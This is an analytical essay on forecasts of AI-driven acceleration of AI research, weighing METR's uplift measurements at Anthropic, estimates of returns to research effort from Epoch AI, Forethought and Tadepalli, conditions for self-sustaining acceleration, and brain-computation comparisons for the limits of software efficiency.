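Suppose that software progress has tripled. If the gain came from labour alone, researchers would have to be about 7.4 times as productive as before. If research compute also rose to three times its expected level, a threefold gain in productivity would be enough. METR's finding about training compute does not show whether research compute rose, because a company can increase the compute for experiments without training larger models. Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, but an incentive to buy more chips does not show how many the company moved into research.

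An experiment can separate these causes more cleanly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because both groups had the same task and time limit, the difference came from the model. But this was a pilot on one task with a result that is easy to check. It also compared two AI systems, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

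### AI's share of the work and its effect on speed

AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026. If AI finished that share instantly and helped with nothing else, and people spent all their time on the remaining 74%, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because people have to check what AI produces.

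Counts of code are even harder to convert into research speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa worked out what such an increase could mean for researchers' productivity. If code is of little use without other work such as planning experiments, researchers would write eight times as much code only if AI made coding at least 23 times as fast. They would spend the saved time on other work, and their overall output would rise 2.75-fold. If coding can instead replace most other work, a much smaller gain in coding speed would lead researchers to spend almost all their time on it.

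In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The word "productivity" is also easy to misunderstand. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with no such AI if every technical employee instead did four hours of work in each hour. On Greenblatt's formula, with research compute unchanged, this would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast. Greenblatt wrote that he would greatly shorten his forecasts if he believed that the gain was real in this sense.

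Controlled studies can err in the other direction. In February 2026, METR (2026) concluded that its estimate of AI's effect on software developers was probably too low. Developers increasingly expected large gains from AI, which affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. As a result, the study missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and probably also the most active AI users, whose gains may matter most for a forecast about AI companies.

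### From a doubling of progress to full automation

A company whose overall rate of progress has doubled must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates this from METR's results. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra attributes the acceleration to better software because training compute did not grow unusually fast. If software normally supplies half of progress, it has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If it supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times. She assumes, as Forethought does, that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software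 progress, or 4- to 9-fold. Because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate for today to about 10-fold.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain, which is close to Cotra's estimate. She compares a tenfold gain to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less because they would duplicate each other's work.

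If METR is right that software at Anthropic now improves 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, partial automation has already passed 2, the lowest speed-up that Forethought allows for full automation. Removing all values below 3 from Forethought's distribution would raise its median from 8 to about 10. This correction is rough because METR compares today's pace with 2024–2025 instead of 2020–2024, Forethought's baseline, and because progress could slow before full automation if the easier improvements run out.

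The result tells us much less about the upper end. The size of the jump depends on how well labour can replace compute, and moderate gains in labour barely distinguish between the possibilities. The table applies the general formula with equal weights on labour and compute, and leaves out the allowance for duplicated work:

| Research labour compared with before AI | Speed-up if ρ = 0 | Speed-up if ρ = −0.2 | Speed-up if ρ = −0.4 |
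|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 900 times | 30 | 10 | 4.8 |

At ten times the labour, the predictions differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's measurement, whose range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress corresponds to about 1.6 to 5 for software. At ASARA's 900 times, the predictions differ sixfold. Cotra's estimate of tenfold labour can't be used to determine ρ either, because it assumes a ρ of 0. If ρ were −0.4, researchers would need to be about 22 times as productive to triple software progress. An independent and reliable measurement of researchers' productivity could therefore help narrow down ρ, but so far the main evidence is what staff say about their own productivity.

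*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the METR team saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is some evidence against a very low cap on speed. But most of the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted, and a bottleneck that appears at a hundred times today's labour might not be visible yet.

Partial automation could also lead people to underestimate the speed-up from full automation. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". As long as people do some of the work, their speed limits the whole process. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research labour would become ten times as productive. At 99% it would become a hundred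 times as productive, and automating the last 1% would remove this limit. A company could therefore see a modest speed-up for years and a much larger one within a few months of full automation.

### When the speed-up sustains itself

A large speed-up does not by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from better AI to AI research and others only for full automation. They instead ask when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI can keep speeding up progress while inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour and training compute, stay constant. In the notation of the growth law, their condition is:

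(1 − β) + λx > 1

Here x is the percentage by which research effort rises when software becomes 1% more efficient. The first term is the direct effect of existing software on the search for improvements, and the second is the effect of better AI on research. Since r = λ/β, the condition simplifies to rx > 1, which does not depend on the initial speed-up. If a new AI system tripled the pace of research but later systems added nothing, x would be zero and progress would slow again from its higher starting point.

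Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the loop needs 15%. This is equivalent to an r of about 1 and an x of about 0.6. The 9% estimate is based on a 16-point gain on the index and reports from Anthropic's engineers that they had become four times as productive. At 15% a point, they would have become about nine times as productive. Staff now report being about 12 times as productive, but this does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold, because they use newer models that should also score higher on the index.

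The 9% may be too high even if the engineers were right, because it equates their productivity with the productivity of research as a whole. If experiments matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, a 9% gain in labour adds only about 4.5% to research effort when compute stays the same. The loop would then be better described as a third of the way to the threshold than three fifths.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a closely related condition and points out that current evaluations measure parts of the loop but not how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research. METR's pilot with Fable 5 measures something close to this, though only for one task. A speed-up of 1.8 would meet the 15% threshold only if Fable 5 scored no more than about four points above Opus 4.6 on the index, because a larger difference would make the gain per point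 too small.

AI may speed up only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, than in designing new architectures. They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the wider economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate alone, so that software improved rapidly while AI made much slower progress on work that is harder to check. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with either a narrow or a broader explosion.

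As AI takes over more of the work, x should rise. In the simple growth law, x reaches 1 at full automation, so r alone then determines whether progress accelerates or slows.

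## How much progress each doubling of research effort buys

Once AI systems do all the research, r determines whether progress accelerates. Forecasters estimate it from the years in which people did the work. If software improved at a steady rate during those years, the growth law gives:

r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If software efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, for example, efficiency doubles about 1.6 times for each doubling of effort, so r is about 1.6. Both growth rates are hard to measure.

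### Software and effort are both hard to measure

Nobody can observe the quality of AI software directly. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the gain in ability that growth in training compute does not explain. Economists estimate productivity the same way, as the output growth that labour and capital do not explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore makes software progress look larger or smaller than it was.

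Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared the published estimates for language models and found error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold progress per year. One method measures how quickly compute falls among models with similar scores, but it often relies on a handful of models. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this implies that software becomes 244 million times as efficient each year. Another method fits a statistical model to many AI systems. When Ho used it, he assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Whitfill argues that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times lower.

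Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year, that interval alone allows an r anywhere from 0.8 to 4.5. Because r depends on the number of doublings, raising the usual threefold estimate to tenfold multiplies r by 2.1 in the formula above, not several-fold as he wrote.

Research effort is also hard to count. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by about 23% a year. If efficiency triples each year, r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is 1.3 using OpenAI's growth rate and 5.3 using the sector's. OpenAI's figure leaves out people whose ideas the company uses, such as academics and researchers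 in other branches of AI, while the sector figure includes many people whose work never reaches a leading model.

Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of research effort. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in productivity at Anthropic is roughly right, research effort there has grown far faster than staff, and dividing recent software progress by staff growth would overstate r.

### Epoch AI's estimates for five kinds of software

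Most forecasts of r start from work Epoch AI published in 2024. Its best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A test is closer to an experiment than to an hour of a researcher's thought, so the figure may not apply to a workforce that grows while compute stays the same.

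For the other four kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of authors who published on the subject. It started with a broad prior distribution for r and updated it on this one observation. The intervals below come from the accompanying paper, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), and are 90% intervals except for chess, which is 95%.

| Software | What improved | Central estimate of r | Interval |
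|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Playing strength, converted into computing time | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Computer vision | Compute needed for training | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of practice needed | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Efficiency | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | Efficiency | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

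Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and those programs have little in common with language models. Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because it has the best data, although computer vision is closer to modern AI. The vision and reinforcement learning figures don't measure how much computing power a finished AI system needs, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips.

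*Estimating Idea Production* also warns against estimating r by simply dividing growth rates, which probably overstates r for chess substantially. The link between effort and progress in chess is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the paper considers it weak evidence that effort causes progress. For example, developers may do more work on a program when it is already improving quickly.

Returns vary a great deal between fields. Epoch AI puts r at about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole. Davidson has estimated it at about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI and 7 for computer hardware in general, though Forethought notes that both may be too high. The published estimates for software are in between, on both sides of the value that separates a fizzle from an explosion.

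### Counting compute as research effort

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was 1.89 for language models, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for vision was 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. On these figures alone, an explosion looks more likely than not.

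They then treated compute for experiments as part of research effort. At OpenAI, compute spending has grown about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. As continuous rates, these are 1.3 and 0.85. About two thirds of research spending goes on compute, so Ho and Whitfill give it two thirds of the weight:

growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

A threefold yearly gain in software is a continuous growth rate of about 1.1, which gives a return r of 0.96 when labour and compute grow together. During a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, and it has a weight of one third, so the return falls to about 0.3. The same adjustment lowers the estimates based on papers to between 0.4 and 0.6, and leaves the top of the interval for language models only just above 1.

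The calculation assumes that companies divide their spending between staff and chips in proportion to what each contributes, and that labour can always replace compute to some extent. If labour is harder to substitute for compute, as Erdil and Barnett expect, the loop would slow down even faster than these figures suggest.

### Forethought's path from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought starts with Epoch AI's estimate of r for computer vision, 1.4, and adjusts it five times to get the median of 1.2 that its simulation uses. The adjustments partly offset one another, and each changes r by more than the net change from 1.4 to 1.2.

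| Adjustment | Calculation | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Earlier AI systems use up some of the gains | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

**Better abilities.** When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model. Forethought estimates how many doublings of the number of AI copies would help research as much as that better model. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of differences in productivity between people suggest 2.5, so Forethought settles on 2. Both of the first two figures include half a doubling because the better model also needs less compute to run.

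Without this gain in ability, the case for acceleration is weak. Forethought separately estimates an r of 1 to 2 from lower running costs alone and concludes that r is fairly likely to be above 1. But that estimate leaves out the reductions for fixed compute and for gains already used up. The last three steps of the main chain together cut r by 70%, and the same cut would lower this estimate to 0.3 to 0.6.

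**Improvements after training.** The factor of 1.45 covers fine-tuning, prompting and tools built around a model. It is Forethought's judgement, with some evidence that the gains are large. Individual techniques often improve performance on a particular kind of task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Forethought also expects such techniques to have diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. The adjustment adds these gains to software progress without adding the effort that produced them. This would not matter if that effort had grown at the same rate as the rest of the field, but work on fine-tuning and reasoning has probably grown much faster.

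To account for fixed experiment compute, Forethought lowers r by only a quarter, whereas Ho and Whitfill divide it by three. Forethought argues that the most valuable experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with companies' compute, so the number of such experiments has not risen, and past progress cannot have depended on a rise.

The smaller cut to r is hard to reconcile with the rest of Forethought's model, which gives labour and compute equal weight. If experiment compute and staff grew at the rates Ho and Whitfill use, labour supplied only about 40% of the growth in research effort. In that case r should fall from 4 to 1.6, and the remaining steps would reduce it to about 0.6. Forethought can avoid this if only the largest experiments count, but Whitfill and Wu found that labour could not replace compute under that same assumption. A company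 would then have a high calculated r but too few experiments for its extra researchers to run.

**Fixed hardware scale.** As computers grew, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, and may have found the easy ones each time. They could not do this if their hardware stayed the same. To estimate the effect, Forethought compares two studies of computer vision. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured progress at a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months.

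The ratio of 9 to 16 is rough. OpenAI's study covers 2012 to 2019 and Epoch AI's continues to 2022, so the different years may explain some of the gap. Forethought adds that progress on truly fixed hardware might be slightly faster than OpenAI's figure, because the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls over time. This step and the previous one both correct for the growth of compute, so they may partly count the same effect twice.

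**Gains used up before full automation.** Forethought assumes that software is about ten OOMs from its ceiling and that r falls steadily to zero along the way, by 0.17 per OOM. It expects about three OOMs of progress by 2030, which would lower r by 0.5. However, the median ceiling in the simulation is 11 OOMs beyond the software that exists at full automation, or about 14 from the starting point. With that ceiling, three OOMs of progress would lower r by only 0.36, to roughly 1.3. The reduction would be even smaller if full automation arrived after fewer than three OOMs.

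The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, so the final figure is close to the one for computer vision in the 2010s. Choosing the other end of the plausible range at two or three steps would give a very different answer. In March 2025, Forethought's best guess was 1 to 4, which it reduced to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware.

### Where the 60% chance of acceleration comes from

Forethought writes that software progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate after the initial speed-up. This figure follows directly from the range it chose for r, 0.4 to 3.6. The share of that log-uniform range above 1 is:

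ln(3.6/1) ÷ ln(3.6/0.4) = 58%

With an equally wide range, a median of 0.9 would give a probability of 45%, and a median of 1.7 would give 74%. The probability therefore adds no evidence beyond the median, and it changes a lot when the median shifts by an amount well within the uncertainty of a single step in the chain.

### Tadepalli's separation of efficiency and capability

All these estimates treat research labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research and gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford.

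Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, all of which a company needs. AI systems can do some of them, and people have to do the rest. More efficient software gives a company more AI labour from the same chips on tasks that AI can already do, while more capable software increases the share of tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold up everything else. The most research that a company can do, however much AI labour it has, is:

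L ÷ h^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, research can speed up at most sixfold while people do half the tasks, and about 370-fold once they do a tenth. If only capability improves, the limit rises, but the company has no additional AI labour to reach it, and its chips have to cover more tasks with less compute for each. Over time, the slower kind of progress determines the overall pace.

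Tadepalli measures each as a ratio like r. For efficiency, he combines four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given result has fallen. He gives half the weight to the cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and the other half to three estimates of training efficiency. The cost of running the models fell 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. Dividing the combined rate of 0.92 a year by the rate of 0.86 for research staff gives returns of 1.07.

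One estimate of capability returns uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The estimate converts this into a share of research using the distribution of human working time across tasks of different lengths, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Software accounts for 46% of the growth in the horizon, and more compute for the rest. These figures give capability returns of 3.45.

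| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion hold in 49% of the simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether they hold, more than for all the other inputs together. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

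The capability estimate is less secure than it looks. The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can last months. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4.

The efficiency estimate is also sensitive to the choice of sources. One of the four, which counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training, gives a rate of 0.09 a year, about a tenth of the rates from the others. Leaving it out raises the estimate of efficiency returns to about 1.26. The data also cover different periods, with staff growth measured from late 2022 and running costs from April 2024 to November 2025.

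The efficiency figure is more relevant to forecasts that start at full automation, because no tasks are left to people. Tadepalli's model never quite reaches full automation, and he says analysing it would require a different model. Including experiment compute, which his model omits, would lower the returns. In the other direction, an AI system that chose experiments better than any person would be more efficient, but a falling price for the same test score does not capture that gain. Forethought doubles its r for greater ability, which explains much of the difference between the two approaches.

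### Progress that depends on scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) is the source of the common estimate that software becomes about three times as efficient each year. It covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It also examined whether some innovations help more in larger training runs and concluded that this effect was negligible, because a statistical model that allowed only for this kind of progress fitted the data about as well as one with no progress at all.

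Gundlach and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining old designs with and without particular innovations. They account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency over the same period. According to Tadepalli's breakdown, scale-dependent changes contributed 2,700-fold of it, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. Retraining is better evidence than a statistical fit to models that differ in many ways at once, even though their result depends on extrapolating from small experiments.

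Because compute grew throughout the period, the usual method attributes to research effort some gains that came from larger training runs, which overstates r by an uncertain amount. Counting only the scale-independent gains would be too strict, because researchers had to invent the Transformer, which is far better than the older LSTM design at any large scale. That count would put Tadepalli's efficiency returns at about 0.1 and rule out a software intelligence explosion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if progress depends on scale, the gain in ability at a fixed compute budget may be much greater for larger budgets. A company that automated research would have one of the largest budgets ever, so each new scale-dependent idea could help it more than past ideas helped their inventors.

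The company would still have to find such ideas. Gundlach and colleagues note that these ideas can look modest in small experiments, so researchers may have to commit a lot of compute before they can recognise them. The team expects that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's adjustment for hardware scale addresses the same problem, but its factor of 9/16 comes from computer vision and predates any measurement of the effect in language models.

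### Progress that comes from data

Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if software efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho doubts that design changes can explain so large a gain. Companies now filter their data heavily and use AI systems to generate more of it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars as of last year.

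Some of these gains would help little in an explosion. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied, with about 3% of the training compute. That looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but developers had to train the larger model first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to use existing abilities, which allows a company to run more AI researchers, but it does not by itself produce more capable ones.

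Spending on data should also count as research effort. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice environments for AI systems. The estimates of r measure effort by authors, papers, staff or compute, and none includes this spending. If data spending has grown faster than the number of researchers, as seems likely, the true returns are lower than the estimates.

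## How far software is from its limits, with human learning as the yardstick

Software cannot improve past its limit, even if r is high. No theory gives this limit, so Forethought estimates it in two steps. It first compares the computation needed to train the first fully automating AI system with the computation a person's brain uses to become an expert. It then guesses how much better than human learning the best possible software could be.

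The first step has some evidence. People become AI researchers within about 30 years, so there is at least one way to learn that takes no more computation than a brain does in that time. If today's methods need far more, better software could in principle close the gap without new chips. The second step has much less evidence, since nobody has seen a learner that is better than people at everything.

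### The computation in a lifetime of learning

Forethought assumes that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication on a computer chip. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations.

The figure of 10^15 comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts in an investigation for the funder Open Philanthropy and summarised it in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). His main method is to count the signals between brain cells. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. Each neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to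 10^17 operations per second. He thinks this is probably enough to cover the changes by which a brain learns, although he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty.

A second method estimates the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales up to the whole. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second could do the work of the retina, which implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But the retina does more than the edge and motion detection he assumed. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith treats these higher figures as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

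Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10%. He finds the arguments for a figure below 10^13 more convincing than those for one above 10^17.

Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, though a cleverer design might need fewer. His 10^15 is an estimate of what is sufficient, not the smallest possible figure or a measurement of what the brain does. Forethought needs only a sufficient figure for its first step, because it argues that software could do at least this well.

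Jake Cannell reaches a similar figure in *Brain Efficiency*, a much-disputed essay, though he criticises Carlsmith for giving weight to poorly informed estimates. He multiplies about 2 × 10^14 synapses by one signal every two seconds and 1 to 10 operations per signal, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second. He adds that memory is also a constraint, because a single 2021 graphics chip could do a brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold all the synapses.

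### The training run on the other side of the comparison

Forethought assumes that training the first fully automating system takes 10^28 operations, 10,000 times as many as a human lifetime. Software would then have four orders of magnitude to gain before it learned as efficiently as a person. This assumes that the trained system gets as much research out of each operation as a brain does. If it needed a hundred times as many operations to do the same work, it would be further behind people than the training comparison suggests.

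The size of the gap depends equally on the two uncertain numbers:

| Operations to train the first fully automating system | Gap if the brain does 10^13 per second | Gap if 10^15 | Gap if 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 5 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| 10^28 | 6 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| 10^29 | 7 OOMs | 5 OOMs | 3 OOMs |

Forethought gives a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude to cover uncertainty about both the brain's computation and the size of the training run. Carlsmith's range for the brain already produces that spread with the training run fixed at 10^28 operations, which leaves no room for uncertainty about the training run. If the brain did more than 10^19 operations per second, as the highest retina-based estimates imply, the first fully automating system would already learn more efficiently than a person.

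The training runs of 2026 use fewer than 10^28 operations. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26, and finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but the estimates come from outsiders. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest run of 2026 used 1.3 × 10^27 operations, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. He derived a figure of this size in a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, where he calculated that chips drawing 300 megawatts can do about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, and that three months of training at 40% of that speed comes to 1.3 × 10^27.

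These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a fourfold range for training compute even for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, and labels the estimate speculative. Nesov's figures also cover only pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out the later stages in which it practises tasks.

Growth at the recent rate would take the largest training run from 1.3 × 10^27 to 10^28 operations in about 15 months, or around the end of 2027. Data centres should be able to support this. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by then. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the site could do 10^28 in a little over two months. Nesov's projection of 2 × 10^28 in 2028 is similar.

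Forethought's assumption therefore fits full automation in late 2027 or 2028. If automation came sooner, the system would have been trained with less compute, perhaps 3 × 10^27 operations, and the gap would be about 3.5 OOMs. Software would have reached the same ability with less compute, so it would already be better and have less room to improve. If full automation came after 2030, the gap could be five OOMs or more.

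Progress need not follow the trend in compute, however. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had more to gain at the time from the later stages of training.

### Seven ways to learn better than a person

Forethought lists seven reasons to think that software could go beyond human learning. Three concern the data that people learn from, and four concern the brain itself:

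| Possible gain | Factor | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a learner of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| Only relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
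| Total | | 4 to 14 |

The factor of 3 for relevance comes from comparing the eight hours a day, at most, that people spend on focused learning with the 24 that an AI system could spend. The factor would be larger for a machine learning expert who also spent years on poetry and history. As for quality, people learn much faster when an outstanding teacher has organised the material, and AI systems could prepare still better material, including demonstrations of work that no person could do.

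The brain also has physical constraints. Its signals travel slowly, and it cannot use the same connection strengths in several places at once, a technique called weight sharing that today's language models depend on. Each synapse adjusts using only nearby information, while the method that trains most AI systems adjusts every part of a network according to its effect on the final error. But computer chips have constraints of their own, such as slow access to memory. The brain's hardware and software also evolved together, whereas chips could not change to suit the software during a software intelligence explosion.

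To estimate the gain from human variation, Forethought imagines combining all the genetic variants that make some people more able than others, which might add 100 IQ points. It assumes that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning would add about 30 points. Gaining 100 points would then take 3.3 doublings, or ten times the computation.

Evolution searches blindly and can miss better designs. Forethought's example is a giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. The human genome can hold no more than about 10^9 bits of instructions, while AI researchers could write far longer learning algorithms or put knowledge directly into a program. Davidson has described this item as a stand-in for all other possible improvements and as the least grounded on the list. Finally, copies of an AI system could share their internal states directly, while people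 have to coordinate through language.

Forethought cuts the total to 4 to 10 OOMs to allow for overlap between the gains. This lowers only the upper end, so the midpoint falls from 9 to 7. If the gains were independent and every value in each range, measured in OOMs, were equally likely, the total would average 9 and exceed 10 about a quarter of the time.

### How the undertraining estimate works

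The first item on the list accounts for the largest share of the range. It comes from a 2022 Google DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, after the model it produced. The researchers examined how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data, and recommended about 20 tokens of data for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model).

The brain has about 10^14 parameters if each synapse counts as one. Forethought counts one data point per second, or 10^9 in 30 years. That is one data point per 100,000 synapses, about two million times fewer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. A smaller brain with more experience should therefore be able to match its performance with much less computation.

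The saving can be calculated from the formula that DeepMind fitted to its experiments:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Training compute is proportional to N × D. With N at 10^14 and D at 10^9, limited parameters add only 0.007 to the loss and limited data adds 1.24, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from a lack of data. Reaching the same loss with the least compute takes about 2.5 × 10^8 parameters and 8.4 × 10^9 tokens, which cuts N × D from 10^23 to 2.1 × 10^18, or by 4.7 orders of magnitude. Tamay Besiroglu, who led Epoch AI's early estimates of r, calculated a reduction of 4.5 orders of magnitude for Forethought.

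The same calculation shows why the result may not apply to brains. Taken literally, it means that a model with 250 million parameters, a sixth the size of GPT-2, could match a human brain after reading eight billion tokens, but models of that size come nowhere near it. Brains must get far more out of each data point than the formula allows, so they may be much less short of data than it implies.

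How much data a person receives also depends on how you count it. Cannell counts about ten billion glances and words in a lifetime. A glance contains roughly 100,000 bits after compression, so the total is about 10^15 bits. The brain's synapses can store about the same amount, at some five bits each. At Cannell's figure of 10 bits per word, 10^15 bits equal 10^14 words. Using that number as D in the formula reduces the saving from 4.7 OOMs to 0.9, just below the low end of Forethought's range. Much of what people see is repetitive, so the useful amount is probably between 10^9 and 10^14 words.

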